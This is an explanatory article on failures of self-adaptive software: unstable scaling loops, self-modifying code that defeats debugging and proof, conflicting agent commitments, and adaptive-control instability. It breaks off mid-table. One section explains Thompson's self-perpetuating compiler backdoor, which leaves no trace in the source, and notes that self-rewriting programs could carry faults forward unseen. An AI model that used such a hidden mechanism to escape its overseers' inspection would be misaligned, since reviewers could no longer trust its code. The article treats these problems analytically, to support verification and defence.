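# How autonomous adaptive software fails: self-modifying code, unstable control loops and conflicting agent commitments

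## Adaptive software and three ways it can fail

Adaptive software evaluates its own behaviour while it runs and changes that behaviour when the results are poor. A familiar example is a web service that measures how busy its servers are and starts or stops some of them to match the traffic. More advanced systems replace their own components or write new code for themselves without a programmer present.

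The definition goes back to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's call for proposals *Self-Adaptive Software*, published on 16 December 1997, describes software that "evaluates its own behavior and changes behavior" when it is failing at its intended job or could do that job better. Such software must have several ways of doing its work and know enough about its own construction to switch between them. It must make the change at run time, so an update written by maintenance staff does not count.

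Adaptive software was meant to speed up repairs. In *Active Software*, a paper for the first workshop on the subject, Robert Laddaga complained that software makers expect to do all their repairs "in the shop". When a fault turns up in use, users have to live with it while programmers redesign, rebuild and retest the software. Laddaga, who was also DARPA's contact for the call, described this as running software "open loop", meaning that nothing that happens in use corrects the program in time to help. He wanted to close the loop by having the program itself detect the need for a change and make it.

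A second argument was that a program that has to handle every situation with instructions written in advance must be about as complicated as its surroundings. Robertson, Laddaga and Shrobe (2000), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the workshop's proceedings, start with a program that expects a number and receives a letter. It can clear the input, warn the user and try again. A robot whose camera has failed cannot recover this way, and may need a different program altogether. They proposed keeping each working program simple and replacing it when circumstances changed.

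### The feedback loop

Adaptive software is built around a feedback loop, in which a system measures a result, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess of IBM divided the loop into four steps that draw on a common store of knowledge: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still uses this scheme to separate the "managed system", which serves the users, from the "managing system", which monitors and adjusts the managed one. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) cites a large survey from 2023 as evidence that industry widely applies the principles behind such designs.

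The web service shows each step at work. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters of machines, has a loop of this kind, which Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* documents in detail. (Strictly, it adds and removes copies of a program, but "servers" will do here.)

- **Monitor:** every 15 seconds, by default, the loop reads the average processor use of the servers.
- **Analyse:** it divides the reading by the target, and does nothing if the two are within 10% of each other.
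- **Plan:** it multiplies the present number of servers by that ratio and rounds up.
- **Execute:** it starts or stops servers until the number is right.

In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 servers are running at 90% and the target is 75%. The loop calculates 50 × 90 ÷ 75 = 60, so it starts ten more servers. If the traffic stays the same, the 60 servers will then run at 75%.

The loop's gain is the size of the correction it makes for a given error. A loop that started only five servers in the same situation would have half the gain. The loop's delay is the time between a correction and the measurement that shows its effect, including the minute or so that a new server may need before it can take traffic. High gain and long delay together can make the loop unstable, so that errors grow or swing without settling even though the loop is working as programmed.

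One feedback loop can also adjust another. *Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems through Feedback Loops* (Brun, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, 2009) describes a web server farm in which a fast loop responds to bursts of traffic while a slow one adjusts the fast loop's rules. A controller that adjusts its own gains in this way is called an adaptive controller. It can cope with slow changes in the system it controls, but it needs several cycles of observation to tell a lasting change from a passing disturbance.

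### How deep the change goes

The server loop changes a setting, the number of servers, but not the program's code. To work out what the service was doing at noon, an engineer needs the code and a record of the settings.

Exchanging components goes further. The service might hold two methods for distributing requests and swap one for the other when traffic becomes uneven. In *Composing adaptive software*, McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues (2004) treat this exchange as one of the two general approaches to adaptation, and say it lets a program adopt algorithms for problems its developers had not foreseen. They also note that programs that recombined their own parts, which existed in the earliest days of computing, were hard to write and debug. The exchange itself can also cause problems. Robertson and colleagues mention the unwanted transient effects that can follow when a system replaces one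 set of sensors with another. In the web service, a new component might start with an empty cache and look slow for a few minutes, just as the loop is evaluating the exchange.

At the deepest level, the program writes new code. DARPA had asked for a little of this in its call, which included generating connecting code from specifications. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026) describes a system that generates new functions while it runs, though only when a user asks for one. Its developers list a full monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop and guardrails against unwanted changes in critical settings as future work. Self-modification is a program's change to its own instructions, components, prompts or tools, so it includes exchanging components and writing code but not changing the number of servers.

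An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, whether or not it contains a language model. A commitment is an agent's promise to bring something about, which binds the agent until a stated condition releases it. Kephart and Chess expected large systems to run on such commitments. One program would negotiate a service from another, the provider would set resources aside, both would check that the agreement held, and they would free the resources when its term ended.

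### Three failures in one web service

**Code that nobody can debug.** Suppose that the web service rewrites its billing routine at two in the morning to make it faster, and again at three. At nine, customers complain that some bills were wrong. The engineer on duty opens the source code and finds a routine that was not running when the errors happened. The error log refers to line numbers in a version that no longer exists, and restarting the service brings back the original code, which removes both the fault and the evidence. Saving every version would help, but the engineer would also need the measurements that prompted each rewrite, because different measurements would have led the program to write different code. Kephart and Chess imagined a much more manageable case, in which an accounting system installs five new modules, tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system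 returns to the old version within minutes. Another program then works out which module was to blame and sends a report to its developer. Returning to a known working version is called a rollback. Repairing the module still depends on a human author who can read it.

**A control loop can amplify the error it is meant to correct.** Suppose the 50 servers are again at 90%, with steady traffic that needs 60, and each reading shows the effect of the order given four passes earlier. The loop orders 60 servers. Fifteen seconds later the reading is still 90%, so the loop multiplies by 1.2 again and orders 72, then 87, then 105. The surplus then begins to show, and the loop starts cutting servers, still using old readings. Ninety seconds after the peak, it is down to 14 servers, fewer than a quarter of what the traffic needs. With half the gain, the same calculation gives a first swing that peaks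 at 75 servers and falls to 49. Neither version has a bug, and demand never changed. Engineers can use control theory to calculate which combinations of gain and delay cause these swings.

The real Kubernetes loop has protections against this. When it is about to add servers, it counts those still starting as if they were running at 0%. In the example, 50 servers at 90% and ten at 0% average exactly 75%, so the loop doesn't place a second order. Before removing servers, it uses the highest number it recommended in the past five minutes. These precautions are sensible, but each has a drawback. The five-minute window, for instance, keeps surplus servers running. The Kubernetes documentation still warns that the number of servers can keep fluctuating, which engineers call thrashing or flapping.

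**Commitments that cannot all hold.** Suppose the service has two agents. One has committed to keeping responses fast, which currently takes 60 servers. The other has committed to keeping spending within a budget that pays for 50. The first agent starts ten servers, the second stops ten, and the cycle repeats because nothing has happened that would release either agent from its commitment. The owner pays for machines that spend much of their time starting up, and the customers still wait. On a graph, this can look like the unstable loop, but smaller corrections and quicker measurements will not fix it, since no number of servers satisfies both agents. Kubernetes' design proposal *KEP-853* provides for a similar division of labour, in which the standard loop only adds servers and a separate process may control their removal. Brun and colleagues also expected trouble in very large systems,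 because different teams build adaptive mechanisms independently and nobody may be able to coordinate them all by design.

All three failures can occur in one system in a single night. The agent responsible for speed adds servers, but responses stay slow because the budget agent removes them. The speed agent evaluates its scaling routine as too weak and rewrites it to order twice as many servers. This doubles the gain, so the swings grow and the budget agent makes deeper cuts. In the morning, the engineer finds wild swings and a scaling routine that has been rewritten several times since they began. Restoring the original routine would calm the swings for a while, but the conflict that prompted the rewriting would remain.

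### The missile question

The founders of the field anticipated at least part of this. Robertson and colleagues conceded that a program that changes itself may be less well understood than one that does not, and asked, "How can we trust a smart missile that may reprogram itself in mid flight?"

They gave two answers. The first was that fixed programs are dangerous too. A missile whose software cannot cope with its surroundings may do something very bad when it fails, so a less brittle, adaptive version should be less of a concern. The second was that the field must understand adaptive software better, with new approaches to testing, debugging and semantics (the mathematical account of what a program means), until proof or testing can justify confidence in deployed systems.

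The comparison in the first answer is fair, but it relies on the unproven assumption that the adaptive version is less brittle. That version may fail less often and in stranger ways. The second answer is a research programme. Robertson and colleagues had some grounds for optimism about it, since a simple program that handles only the present situation should be easier to check than one that handles every situation. But somebody also has to check the machinery that picks or writes the next program, and the switch from one program to the next.

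Laddaga thought that the "hardest and most important problem" lay in evaluation, and DARPA had put run-time evaluation first among its research topics. Processor use is easy to measure, but it is harder to check whether a program has correctly recognised a target in a blurred image, because at run time there may be no right answer to compare with. Laddaga expected that such programs would have to estimate their success by probabilistic reasoning. Checking also takes time, most of which looks wasted because most results are fine.

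All the failures in the web service involve this problem. The service adopted the billing routine because its evaluation measured speed and missed the wrong totals. The unstable loop evaluated outdated conditions. Each of the conflicting agents evaluated its own commitment correctly, but no part of the system evaluated the combined result. Even with perfect measurement, the goal itself could still be wrong. Kephart and Chess warned that self-managing systems would greatly magnify the consequences of any mistake in stating goals, and that such mistakes would be very hard to trace.

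### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof can cover every case, including those no tester would think of, but it holds only for a model of the system and under stated assumptions. Brun and colleagues list what someone should establish about a feedback loop: that the sensors give a good enough picture, that the control strategy suits the problem, that the available actions can make the necessary corrections, and that the corrections arrive in time and preserve stability. Verification means showing by proof or exhaustive checking that a system or its model has a stated property, and the choice of property matters too. Sun, Ma and colleagues point out that most verification of distributed systems had dealt with safety, the guarantee that nothing bad happens. Programs that manage clusters have another characteristic fault: after an ill-timed failure, they may never reach the desired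 state. Sun (2025) built cluster controllers with proofs of correctness but still argued for continued testing, partly because bugs can arise where verified and unverified systems meet.

Experiments can isolate a cause. A researcher can double the delay while holding the traffic steady, or run the same agents with and without a way to communicate. But experiments are limited in scale. Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complicated as the real one, and suggested trying new components in service alongside older, trusted ones.

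Incident reports describe failures in deployed systems. A good report establishes the order of events and proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, often through a combination of circumstances that no experimenter had thought to set up. It cannot give a failure rate, because uneventful days produce no reports, and the organisation that writes it may have an interest in its conclusions. Field studies, which follow many systems or transactions over months or years, can measure failure rates and the harm to users. Causes are harder to establish this way, because researchers usually see prices, edits or outages from outside and have to infer what the programs were doing.

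## What theory says about debugging and proving code that changes itself

An engineer debugging an ordinary program assumes that the source code describes the program that ran and that the same inputs will reproduce the failure. If both assumptions hold, the engineer can repeat the failure, stopping the program a little earlier each time, to find the first step that departs from the source code. Self-modification undermines both assumptions, as even a very small program can show.

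### One overwritten instruction

The program below sends bills. Line 3 looks up each customer's discount in a database, and line 5 replaces line 3 when the database is slow.

```
1  read customer, price, quantity
2  total = price * quantity
3  discount = look_up(customer)
4  send bill for (total - discount); update today's counters
5  if the last look_up took over 50 ms:
       overwrite line 3 with "discount = discounts_today / bills_today"
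6  go to line 1
```

The replacement gives every customer the day's average discount, which is quick to calculate and about right in total. Both counters reset to zero at midnight, so the first order after midnight makes line 3 divide by zero, and the program crashes.

A static analyser, which examines a program without running it, finds no division among the program's instructions. It reports that division by zero cannot happen and that every customer gets their own discount. Both findings are correct for the code as written but wrong for the program as it runs. Standard analysers work from a control-flow graph, a map of which instruction can follow which, and *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* points out that no such graph is available for a program that can modify its own code. A more cautious analyser might detect that line 5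 writes into the program. But unless it can also work out what line 5 writes, it has to assume that line 3 could hold any instruction, including a jump to anywhere, and then it can guarantee almost nothing.

Breakpoints fail in a different way. To set one, a debugger usually replaces the chosen instruction with a trap that halts the program, and saves the original to restore later. If the engineer sets a breakpoint on line 3, line 5 overwrites the trap and the program doesn't stop there. If the engineer then removes the breakpoint, the debugger may restore the saved instruction, the database look-up, which repairs the fault the engineer was looking for. Many processors can avoid this problem by watching an address without altering the code there, though the debugger will still display the old text of line 3.

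The crash report gives "division by zero, line 3". Line 3 of the source is a database look-up, so the engineer will probably search the look-up function for a division, and may find one.

Even a copy of the computer's memory may not show which instructions the processor executed. Processors keep recent instructions in a small, fast store called the instruction cache. In Myreen's model in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, if a program changes an instruction in main memory while the cache still holds the old one, the processor can execute the old instruction even though it is no longer in memory. In its manual, which Myreen cites, Intel tells programmers to store the new code and make a jump before executing it.

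### Repeating the failure

Restarting the billing program restores the look-up on line 3. If the engineer then replays the same orders in the same sequence across midnight, the failure will recur only if the database also takes more than 50 milliseconds to reply at some point before midnight. The database's reply time has become one of the program's inputs, but nobody recorded it.

Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, recall the classical result that an ordinary program can simulate any self-modifying one on a deterministic machine. For the billing program, a programmer would write a fixed interpreter, store the six lines in a table, and let line 5 change the table. Breakpoints and analysers work on the interpreter because it never changes, but they give information about the interpreter, and the fault is in the table.

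Morse and Kozsik also object that the classical result leaves out timing, concurrency and the processor's internal state. Once these count as part of a program's behaviour, simulating it faithfully takes detectably more computation. They use this to protect software from tampering, by tying the program's integrity checks to how long its self-modifying code takes to run. An engineer with a debugger faces much the same problem as a tamperer, because pausing the billing program during a look-up pushes the look-up past 50 milliseconds and triggers a rewrite that would not otherwise have happened.

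Tools can keep track of the changes, but doing so slows the program. Bruening (2004) describes a tool that runs a program from its own copy of the code and therefore has to detect when the original changes. The faster method is to write-protect the memory pages that contain code, so that any attempt to change them alerts the tool. This fails when the writing instruction is on the same page as its target, as would almost certainly be the case for lines 3 and 5. The tool then has to compare its copy with the original at the start of every fragment of code, and check again after every write. Bruening describes these checks as slow and reserves them for self-modifying code.

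An engineer with a log of every overwrite and the measurement that prompted it could reconstruct the midnight crash in minutes, but the log would not help them decide beforehand whether to allow the overwrite.

### No general test for a safe change

A program that could check each change before making it would avoid most of these problems. The theory of such checks comes from work on updating software without shutting it down, where a human usually writes the new version. In *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) defined when a change to a running program is valid and proved that validity is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly for every program and every change.

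Jalili Kordkandi (2017), in *Towards Change Validation in Dynamic System Updating Frameworks*, restates their definition. An update is valid if the updated program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached if started from scratch. From that state onwards, it no longer matters that the program was updated while running.

The undecidability is closely related to Turing's halting problem. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. One way to show the connection is to take any program Q and build an update around it.

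1. The new version, when someone starts it from scratch, goes directly to its main loop and never runs Q.
2. A running program that receives the update first runs Q, as if Q were a routine for converting the old data. It then clears its memory and enters the main loop.
3. While Q runs, the updated program is in states that the new version never enters on its own. If Q finishes, the updated program arrives in the main loop, which is an ordinary state of the new version.

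The update is therefore valid if and only if Q halts. Anyone with a general validity checker could use it to solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, so no such checker can exist.

Checkers that sometimes answer "don't know" are still possible. Gupta and colleagues worked out sufficient conditions for programs in a procedural language, which consist of functions that call one another. These conditions typically require that certain functions are not running when the change is made. Jalili Kordkandi shows why with a function foo that calls a function bar. The new version adds a parameter to bar and adjusts foo to supply it. If the update arrives just before the old foo makes its call, foo will call a version of bar that no longer exists, and the program will crash. Waiting for foo to return removes the danger. Sufficient conditions let a checker approve many ordinary updates with certainty,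 but the checker will also refuse or delay some harmless ones, and a function that never returns can delay an update forever.

Inspecting only the program's internal state can also miss an unsafe update. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a client obtains a security token from one component and a server later asks the same component to verify it. The old and new versions of the component are both correct, but if the update happens between the two requests, the new version cannot verify the old token and the system deadlocks. The component has only one internal state, so inspecting it can't reveal whether a token is outstanding. The paper proposes a separate run-time monitor that tracks the messages exchanged and permits the update when it is safe at that moment, even if it would be unsafe at other times.

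Researchers also dispute whether the 1996 definition of a valid update is the right one. Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012), in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, applied it to vsftpd, a real file server that introduced a limit on connections from a single host in version 1.1.2. Suppose a host already has more connections than the limit when the update arrives. If the server keeps them open indefinitely, it never reaches a state that the new version could have reached, so the update counts as invalid. If it disconnects every user, the update counts as valid, even though the reason for updating without a restart was to avoid disconnecting them.

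Hayden and colleagues concluded that programmers should write down what each update has to preserve for users, for example that a stored value is still there after the update. Their tool merges the old and new versions into one program that can switch from old to new at any permitted point, which ordinary checking tools can then examine. On test updates that included six releases of the Redis database, they found mistakes in the data conversion code, some planted and some accidental. The method could carry over to adaptive software if the program submitted each rewrite for checking before running it. Someone else would still have to write the properties, because otherwise the program would set the standard for its own rewrites.

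### Clean source, corrupted program

Even an engineer who keeps every version of the source and reads it carefully can miss a fault in the program that runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this the subject of his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His argument has three stages and uses the C compiler, which translates C source code into an executable program and is itself written in C.

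1. **A program can reproduce itself.** It is possible to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source, along with any amount of extra baggage.
2. **A compiler can retain what its source no longer contains.** To teach the compiler that "\v" stands for a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write the tab's character code, 11, into the compiler's source. After compiling and installing that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v". Every later compiler will translate "\v" correctly, although the number 11 now exists only in the executable.
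3. **A Trojan horse can survive in the same way.** The attacker adds code that recognises the source of the Unix login command and inserts a secret password. A second addition recognises the source of the compiler and inserts both additions. After compiling once, the attacker deletes both from the source, and each new compiler puts them back.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had read of the possibility in Karger and Schell's 1974 Air Force review of the Multics operating system.

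Wheeler (2009) gave a full reply 25 years later in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method compiles the suspect compiler's source twice. In the simplest case, where a compiler compiles itself, the first pass uses an unrelated compiler that the investigator trusts. The result should behave as the source prescribes, but its machine instructions differ from the suspect executable's because two compilers rarely translate a program identically. The second pass uses this new compiler to compile the same source. Two compilers that behave identically produce identical output, so the final executable should match the suspect one bit for bit. A Trojan horse of Thompson's kind would produce a difference, unless the trusted compiler contained it too.

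Wheeler proved formally that, under stated assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to its source. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the large industrial compiler GCC. The method does not show that the source itself is harmless, and it needs a build that gives the same result every time.

Thompson's argument applies to adaptive software even without an attacker, because a program that modifies its own compiler or other tools could pass a fault from version to version with no trace in the source. An engineer can apply Wheeler's method to saved source code, using a compiler that the program has never been able to change. The method doesn't work on code that exists only in the memory of a running process, because there is no source to recompile.

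### Proving things about code that changes

The usual way to prove a program correct is Hoare logic. A Hoare triple, {p} c {q}, means that if condition p holds before the code c runs, then q holds afterwards. The logic assumes that c does not change while it runs, and it suits machine code poorly for other reasons too. Jensen, Benton and Kennedy (2013), in *High-Level Separation Logic for Low-Level Code*, note that machine code mixes code with data and that such programs do not, in general, run to completion, so there may be no final state for q to describe.

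In 2007 Cai, Shao and Vaynberg dropped the assumption that code is fixed and treated instructions as ordinary data that a program may change. A proof about the billing program would then have to cover both possible contents of line 3. The look-up causes no difficulty, but the division requires a proof that bills_today is never zero. That proof fails because bills_today is zero at midnight, which is the fault the static analyser missed. Myreen describes their examples as small programs for two types of processor. Their logic ignores the instruction cache, and its results cover only partial correctness, meaning that the answer is right if the program finishes.

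In 2010 Myreen verified a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions while the program runs. His logic treats code as data that is safe to execute, and one condition for safety is that the instruction cache agrees with memory. He built two versions, the simpler of which translates everything and then runs the result. The incremental version translates only what it needs. At first, every jump in its output is a call to the code generator. When the program reaches such a call, the generator translates the missing section and overwrites the call with a direct jump, so it changes the code that called it.

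The generated machine code depends on the input because the generator translates only the branches that the program takes. A proof is still possible because every step preserves a condition, called an invariant. Each jump in memory is either a call to the generator for the right destination or a direct jump to a correct translation of it, and the only possible change is from the first form to the second. Myreen used this invariant to prove that the machine code reproduces every successful run of the input program.

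Such a proof can cover rewrites that nobody foresaw because the rule for rewriting is fixed, and so is the meaning that every rewrite must preserve. A web service that creates a new billing method has no fixed rule for the change and no fixed meaning to preserve.

### Programs that prove their own rewrites

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself if it can first prove the rewrite useful. Alongside its ordinary work, it runs a proof searcher, which starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code and environment and the reward it should maximise. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a new program now will bring more expected reward than keeping the current code and continuing the search. When it finds one, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace even the searcher.

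The proof must show that switching to the rewrite now is better than continuing the search, including the chance of finding a still better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore concluded that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the reward. That qualification is important because a Gödel machine could prove that the faulty billing line is an improvement if the axioms omit the fact that the counters reset at midnight. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may have no proof, and finding proofs for the others can take impractically long. More recent agents that rewrite their own code use tests instead of proofs.

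In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a deeper problem with having an agent hand over to a successor that uses the same standard of proof. For example, suppose a billing agent acts only if it can prove, in some mathematical theory T, that the action overcharges nobody. It is evaluating whether to replace itself with a faster agent that follows the same rule.

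1. The agent cannot check all its successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be.
2. It can read the successor's code and prove a general fact: whenever the successor acts, T proves that the action is safe.
3. It needs a different fact, that the action really is safe.
4. To get from one to the other, the agent needs the principle "if T proves a statement, then the statement is true", and it must prove this principle within T.
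5. Löb's theorem rules this out. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T already proves S. If T could prove the principle for every statement, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

The theorem has a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Add the axiom "S is false" to T. The enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove S, and therefore that the new axiom does not contradict T. This is a proof of its own consistency, so the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Since "S is false" contradicts T, T proves S.

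The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation loses some strength, so a chain of successors starting from a given theory ends after a limited number of handovers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a construction in which the theory contains a number with an unspecified value. Each agent guarantees its successor for one step fewer than that number. Since no axiom fixes the number, every generation can use the same axioms, but the guarantee covers only an unspecified finite period. Another line of work replaces certainty with probability and allows a system to make statements about its own probabilities that are accurate to within an arbitrarily small error. None of these approaches recovers the simple principle the agent started with as its goal.

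In engineering practice, it is easier to keep the proof checker outside the part that changes. Myreen carried out his proofs in HOL4, a separate theorem prover, and his compiler never has to reason about its own reliability. An adaptive program could submit every rewrite, with a proof, to a small checker that it cannot modify. Engineers would have to trust the checker, as they already trust arithmetic. The Löbian obstacle matters when a system must justify replacing the checker itself.

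### What a proof costs

Myreen's proofs total 12,670 lines, of which 8,182 came from earlier work on processors and proof automation. Proving the compiler that translates everything in advance correct took 1,231 new lines, and proving the one that overwrites its own code took 2,550, about twice as many. The proofs cover an input language of eight instructions and a translation without optimisations. The running program found the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 in 0.13 seconds, the same time as an optimised C program.

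Switching between two versions that programmers have already written takes less work to check. In tests by Hayden and colleagues, checking a merged program took roughly four times as long as checking a single version. A tool that explores possible executions, but can miss some, handled every test program, often in under a minute. A stricter tool verified many of the small programs written for the study. The formal treatment covers only programs that do one thing at a time, which excludes much server software.

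Proofs about programs that patch arbitrary machine code are still at an early stage. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a system for machine-checked proofs about code that alters its own instructions, or even parts of them. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs running software.

In open-ended rewriting, where the program invents new code to meet a goal, nobody can say in advance how much work proof will take, because each rewrite needs its own proof and the search for it may never end. Exhaustively checking a simplified model can take less work, but it doesn't prove the code itself correct. Someone also has to choose which property to prove. If the billing program is only required never to crash, the overwritten line fails only at midnight, and adding a test for zero would make it acceptable. But the line is wrong from the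 first bill if the requirement is that customers receive their own discounts.

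## What control theory says about adaptive loops that become unstable

A proof about a program's code cannot show whether its feedback loop is stable, because stability also depends on how strongly and how quickly the rest of the system responds. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback loops, accounts for these responses.

### How much delay a gain can tolerate

Take a large web service that needs 1,000 servers, and let e(t) be the number it lacks at step t. A negative value means a surplus. At each step the loop orders a fraction k of the shortage in its latest measurement, but that measurement is d steps old:

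```
e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−d)
```

Here k is the gain and d is the delay. To check whether errors die away, engineers look for solutions in which every step multiplies the error by the same number z. Substituting e(t) = z^t gives the polynomial equation z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0, and the loop is stable if every root has a magnitude less than 1. *Control Strategies for Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, by Filieri, Maggio and colleagues, describes finding such roots as the standard way to assess stability when a formula links a system's input to its output.

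With no delay, the only root is 1 − k, so the loop is stable for any gain between 0 and 2. With a delay of one step, there are two roots, whose product is k. Above k = 0.25 the roots are complex, which means the error swings, and each has size √k, so the gain limit is 1. For a delay of d steps, the limit is 2 sin(90° / (2d + 1)), which gives about 0.618 for two steps and 0.445 for three. The earlier scaling loop that peaked at 105 servers had a gain of 1 and a delay of three steps, if one measures its errors as ratios. Even half that gain would be just above the limit.

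The service has exactly the right number of servers until a jump in traffic leaves it 100 short. The table shows how a loop with k = 0.8 responds.

| Step | No delay | Delay of 1 | Delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −60 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 |
| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 |
| 7 | 0 | 55 | −108 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 |
| 15 | 0 | 2 | −320 |
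| 20 | 0 | 13 | 455 |

Without delay, the shortage disappears in four steps. With a delay of one step, the loop overshoots by 76 and then settles through smaller and smaller swings. With a delay of two steps, each swing is larger than the last. To avoid swings, the gain must be much lower, at most 0.25 for a delay of one step and about 0.15 for two.

Engineers who tune such a loop on a quiet night, when new servers start within one step, may reasonably accept a gain of 0.8. On a busy day, hundreds of servers load their software from the same store at once and take two steps to start. With the same code and settings, the loop now diverges, at a time when instability does the most harm. If the swings then set off an overload that sustains itself, the overload may continue even after servers start within one step again.

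Filieri and colleagues give starting a virtual machine as an example of a slow control. They advise designers either to base each action on a prediction of the system's behaviour or to wait until the effect of the last action is measurable. Waiting works for the example loop with a delay of two steps. If it acts only at every third step, each measurement includes the whole effect of the previous order, and the limit returns to 2. However, the loop may then not react to a new jump in traffic for three steps.

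### Two stable loops that fail together

Suppose now that two teams have each given the service a scaling loop, and neither team knows about the other's. Both loops have the same target, a gain of 0.6 and a delay of one step. Alone, either one brings a shortage of 100 servers to below 10 within nine steps. When both are running, each responds to the whole shortage:

```
e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.6 · e(t−1) − 0.6 · e(t−1) = e(t) − 1.2 · e(t−1)
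```

The combined gain of 1.2 is above the limit of 1. The service goes from 100 servers short to 140 too many at step 3, then 191 short at step 6 and 255 too many at step 9. Both loops have the same target, unlike the speed and budget agents, whose commitments could not both be met. Lowering both gains to 0.3 would fix the instability.

Tests of each loop on its own will always miss interference between the loops' adjustments. Brun and colleagues list how these adjustments interfere among the questions to settle during development, but a team can only answer that question if they know the other loop exists.

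### Controllers that adjust their own gains

Choosing a safe gain requires knowing how much effect each correction has. If the service moves to machines that are twice as fast and the loop keeps ordering the same number, each order has twice the effect. A gain of 0.6 then acts like a gain of 1.2, as it would if someone added a second loop.

Aircraft designers met this problem in the 1950s, because the right gain for an autopilot changes with flight conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe how this led to adaptive controllers. (Early schemes flew with little analysis behind them, and the lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2018) list the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967 among the disasters.)

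One common design uses a reference model, a formula for how the system ought to respond to a command. The controller compares the real response with the model's and changes its gain to reduce the difference. In the simplest case, with the system under control known as the plant, the scheme looks like this:

```
plant:        dy/dt   = a·y + u        (a is unknown)
controller:   u       = r − θ·y        (θ is the adjustable gain)
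model:        dy_m/dt = r − m·y_m      (the designer chooses m > 0)
error:        e       = y − y_m
```

The command is r, the output is y and the controller's action is u. If θ equaled a + m, the plant would behave exactly like the model, but the designer doesn't know a.

The earliest widely known update rule, the MIT rule of 1958, changes the gain θ in the direction that reduces the square of the error e: dθ/dt = −γ·e·(∂e/∂θ), where γ sets the speed of adaptation. This adjustment is itself a feedback loop with its own gain and delay. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the rule can become unstable, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gain is long enough.

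Researchers therefore began to derive update rules from stability proofs. For the plant above, such a rule is dθ/dt = γ·e·y. If the output is positive and higher than the model's, the gain rises and pulls the output down. The proof uses a single quantity that combines the output error with the error in the gain:

```
V = e²/2 + (θ − a − m)²/(2γ)
```

The equations for the plant, model and update rule together give dV/dt = −m·e², which is never positive. V therefore cannot grow, so both errors stay bounded, and the output error goes to zero. The gain need not reach a + m, however, as long as its remaining error has no effect on the output under the commands the system receives.

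### How noise makes a gain drift

The proof assumes perfect measurements, no disturbances and a plant of exactly the expected form. Suppose the target is zero and the plant is already at rest there. The error then equals the measured output, and the update rule becomes dθ/dt = γ·y². Because y² is never negative, the gain can never fall. With γ = 1 and sensor noise that gives the reading a root-mean-square value of 0.1, the gain rises by 0.01 every second, or 36 in an hour, while the output appears steady.

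A disturbance v acting on the plant causes a similar problem. It changes the result of the proof to dV/dt = −m·e² + e·v, which can be positive whenever the error is smaller than v/m. Large errors still shrink, but inside that narrow band the controller may be adjusting its gain in response to the disturbance rather than to its own errors.

Real plants have delays and small lags that the equations omit, so the rising gain eventually exceeds a limit like those in the server example. Without these delays and lags, a very high gain would do no harm.

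### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 several adaptive control methods had proofs of stability. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) challenged the practical value of these methods with an analysis and simulations of a very simple plant. Engineers usually cite their 1985 journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

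The usual notation for such a plant is a transfer function, in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The designer assumes the plant is 2/(s + 1), whose output approaches twice its input with a time constant of one second. The simulated plant has an extra factor that the designer has left out:

```
plant:        y   = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u
model:        y_m = 3/(s + 3) · r
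controller:   u   = k_y·y + k_r·r
```

Both gains adapt, starting from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14. The extra factor is almost impossible to detect with slow signals. For a sine wave of 1 radian per second, it changes the size of the output by less than half a percent and its phase by less than 8 degrees. But at 16.1 radians per second, the plant's total lag reaches 180 degrees, so the output falls when the input rises. The simulated plant therefore becomes unstable if k_y is fixed below about −17, whereas the assumed plant would remain stable under negative feedback of any strength.

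Rohrs and colleagues ran the controller with various commands and with disturbances added to the output:

| Command r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
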